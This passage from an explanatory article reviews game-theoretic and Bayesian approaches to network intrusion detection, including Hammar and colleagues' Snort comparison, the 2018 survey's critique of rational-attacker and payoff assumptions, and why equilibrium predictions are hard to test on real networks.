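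In their game, each player considers several possible models, updates its beliefs about them with Bayes' rule and plans a few steps ahead. In one simulation, every attempted attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates of up to 80%. Its beliefs settled on the values that best fitted its observations, but those values were still wrong. In other simulations, the defender's costs rose as its beliefs moved further from the truth.

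Hammar and colleagues then tested the method against Snort on an emulated network of 64 servers. Partway through, they changed how often clients and the attacker set off alerts. The next table gives the share of events that two fixed rules would flag, calculated from their alert rates.

| Fixed rule | Clients, before | Attacker, before | Clients, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag high-priority alerts only | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
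| Flag medium- and high-priority alerts | 15% | 60% | 60% | 90% |

Before the change, a medium-priority alert is three times as likely to come from the attacker's traffic as from a client's. Afterwards the ratio is reversed, so neither rule suits both periods. The learning defender and the high-priority Snort setting blocked the least client traffic, and the learning defender and the medium-priority setting blocked the most attacker traffic.

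This test was easier than the simulation with only wrong models, because the defender knew both alert patterns from the start and only had to notice which one applied. The attacker also attacked at every step and never adapted.

### The 2018 survey and the modellers' replies

Kiennert, Ismail and colleagues (2018) reviewed games and Markov decision processes for intrusion detection in *A Survey on Game-Theoretic Approaches for Intrusion Detection and Response Optimization*. They found valuable insights in this work but criticised its assumptions and methods of validation. One of the four, Jean Leneutre, is also the co-author of Chen and Leneutre, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

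Most of these games assume that the attacker is rational. Rehak and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system prepared for a perfectly informed attacker is also protected against weaker ones. Hammar and Stadler similarly let their attacker see everything the defender sees. Rehak and colleagues' argument is sound for zero-sum games but fails in the simplest game, where the defender loses more if the attacker gives up. Preparing for the worst attacker can also mean blocking more clients than ordinary attackers would justify.

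There are several ways to deal with the assumption that payoffs are known. A safe strategy can be computed without the attacker's payoffs, a sensitivity analysis shows which payoff errors matter, and fictitious play uses a record of the opponent's behaviour in place of its payoffs. All three still require the defender to know its own payoffs, which can also be hard to get right, as the disconnected company shows.

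The survey's complaint about validation still applied to most of the work that Hammar and colleagues compared with their own in 2024. Of the 16 earlier studies in their comparison, 11 used simulation, two relied on mathematical analysis alone and three used a testbed. Hammar and Stadler did not try their 2023 strategies on a live network, for safety reasons. They argue that the strategies should work on one because the strategies did almost as well on the emulated network as in simulation. That result supports their model of the alerts, but it doesn't test the payoffs or the list of attack commands, which were the same in both settings.

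### Could the equilibrium fail a test?

In the self-play experiments, the attacker learned to minimise the defender's payoff because the researchers had set up a zero-sum game. After training, neither program could gain much by changing its strategy, so the two strategies were close to an equilibrium. This shows that the algorithm solves the game, but it is not evidence that real attackers behave as the game assumes.

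Records from a real network wouldn't be enough to test the simplest game, because its payoffs can be chosen to match any pair of attack and monitoring rates. Suppose attacks come on 12% of days and a firm monitors on 40% of days. Setting F/(G+M) to 0.136 and B/L to 0.667 reproduces both rates. If the firm used these records to infer its attackers' payoffs by assuming an equilibrium, it couldn't also use them to test that assumption.

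A real test requires changing one payoff and seeing which rate moves. A firm could halve the cost of unnecessary monitoring, for example by automating part of the work. In the base case, the attack rate should then fall from 33% to 20% while the monitoring rate stays at 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the firm would need about 170 days of records from each side of the change. It would also have to find out about every attack on the days when it wasn't monitoring, and nothing else that matters to attackers could change in the meantime.

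These models are much easier to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. In the Leipzig experiment on theft and inspection, the equilibrium implied that a higher penalty would change only the inspection rate, but the theft rate changed too.
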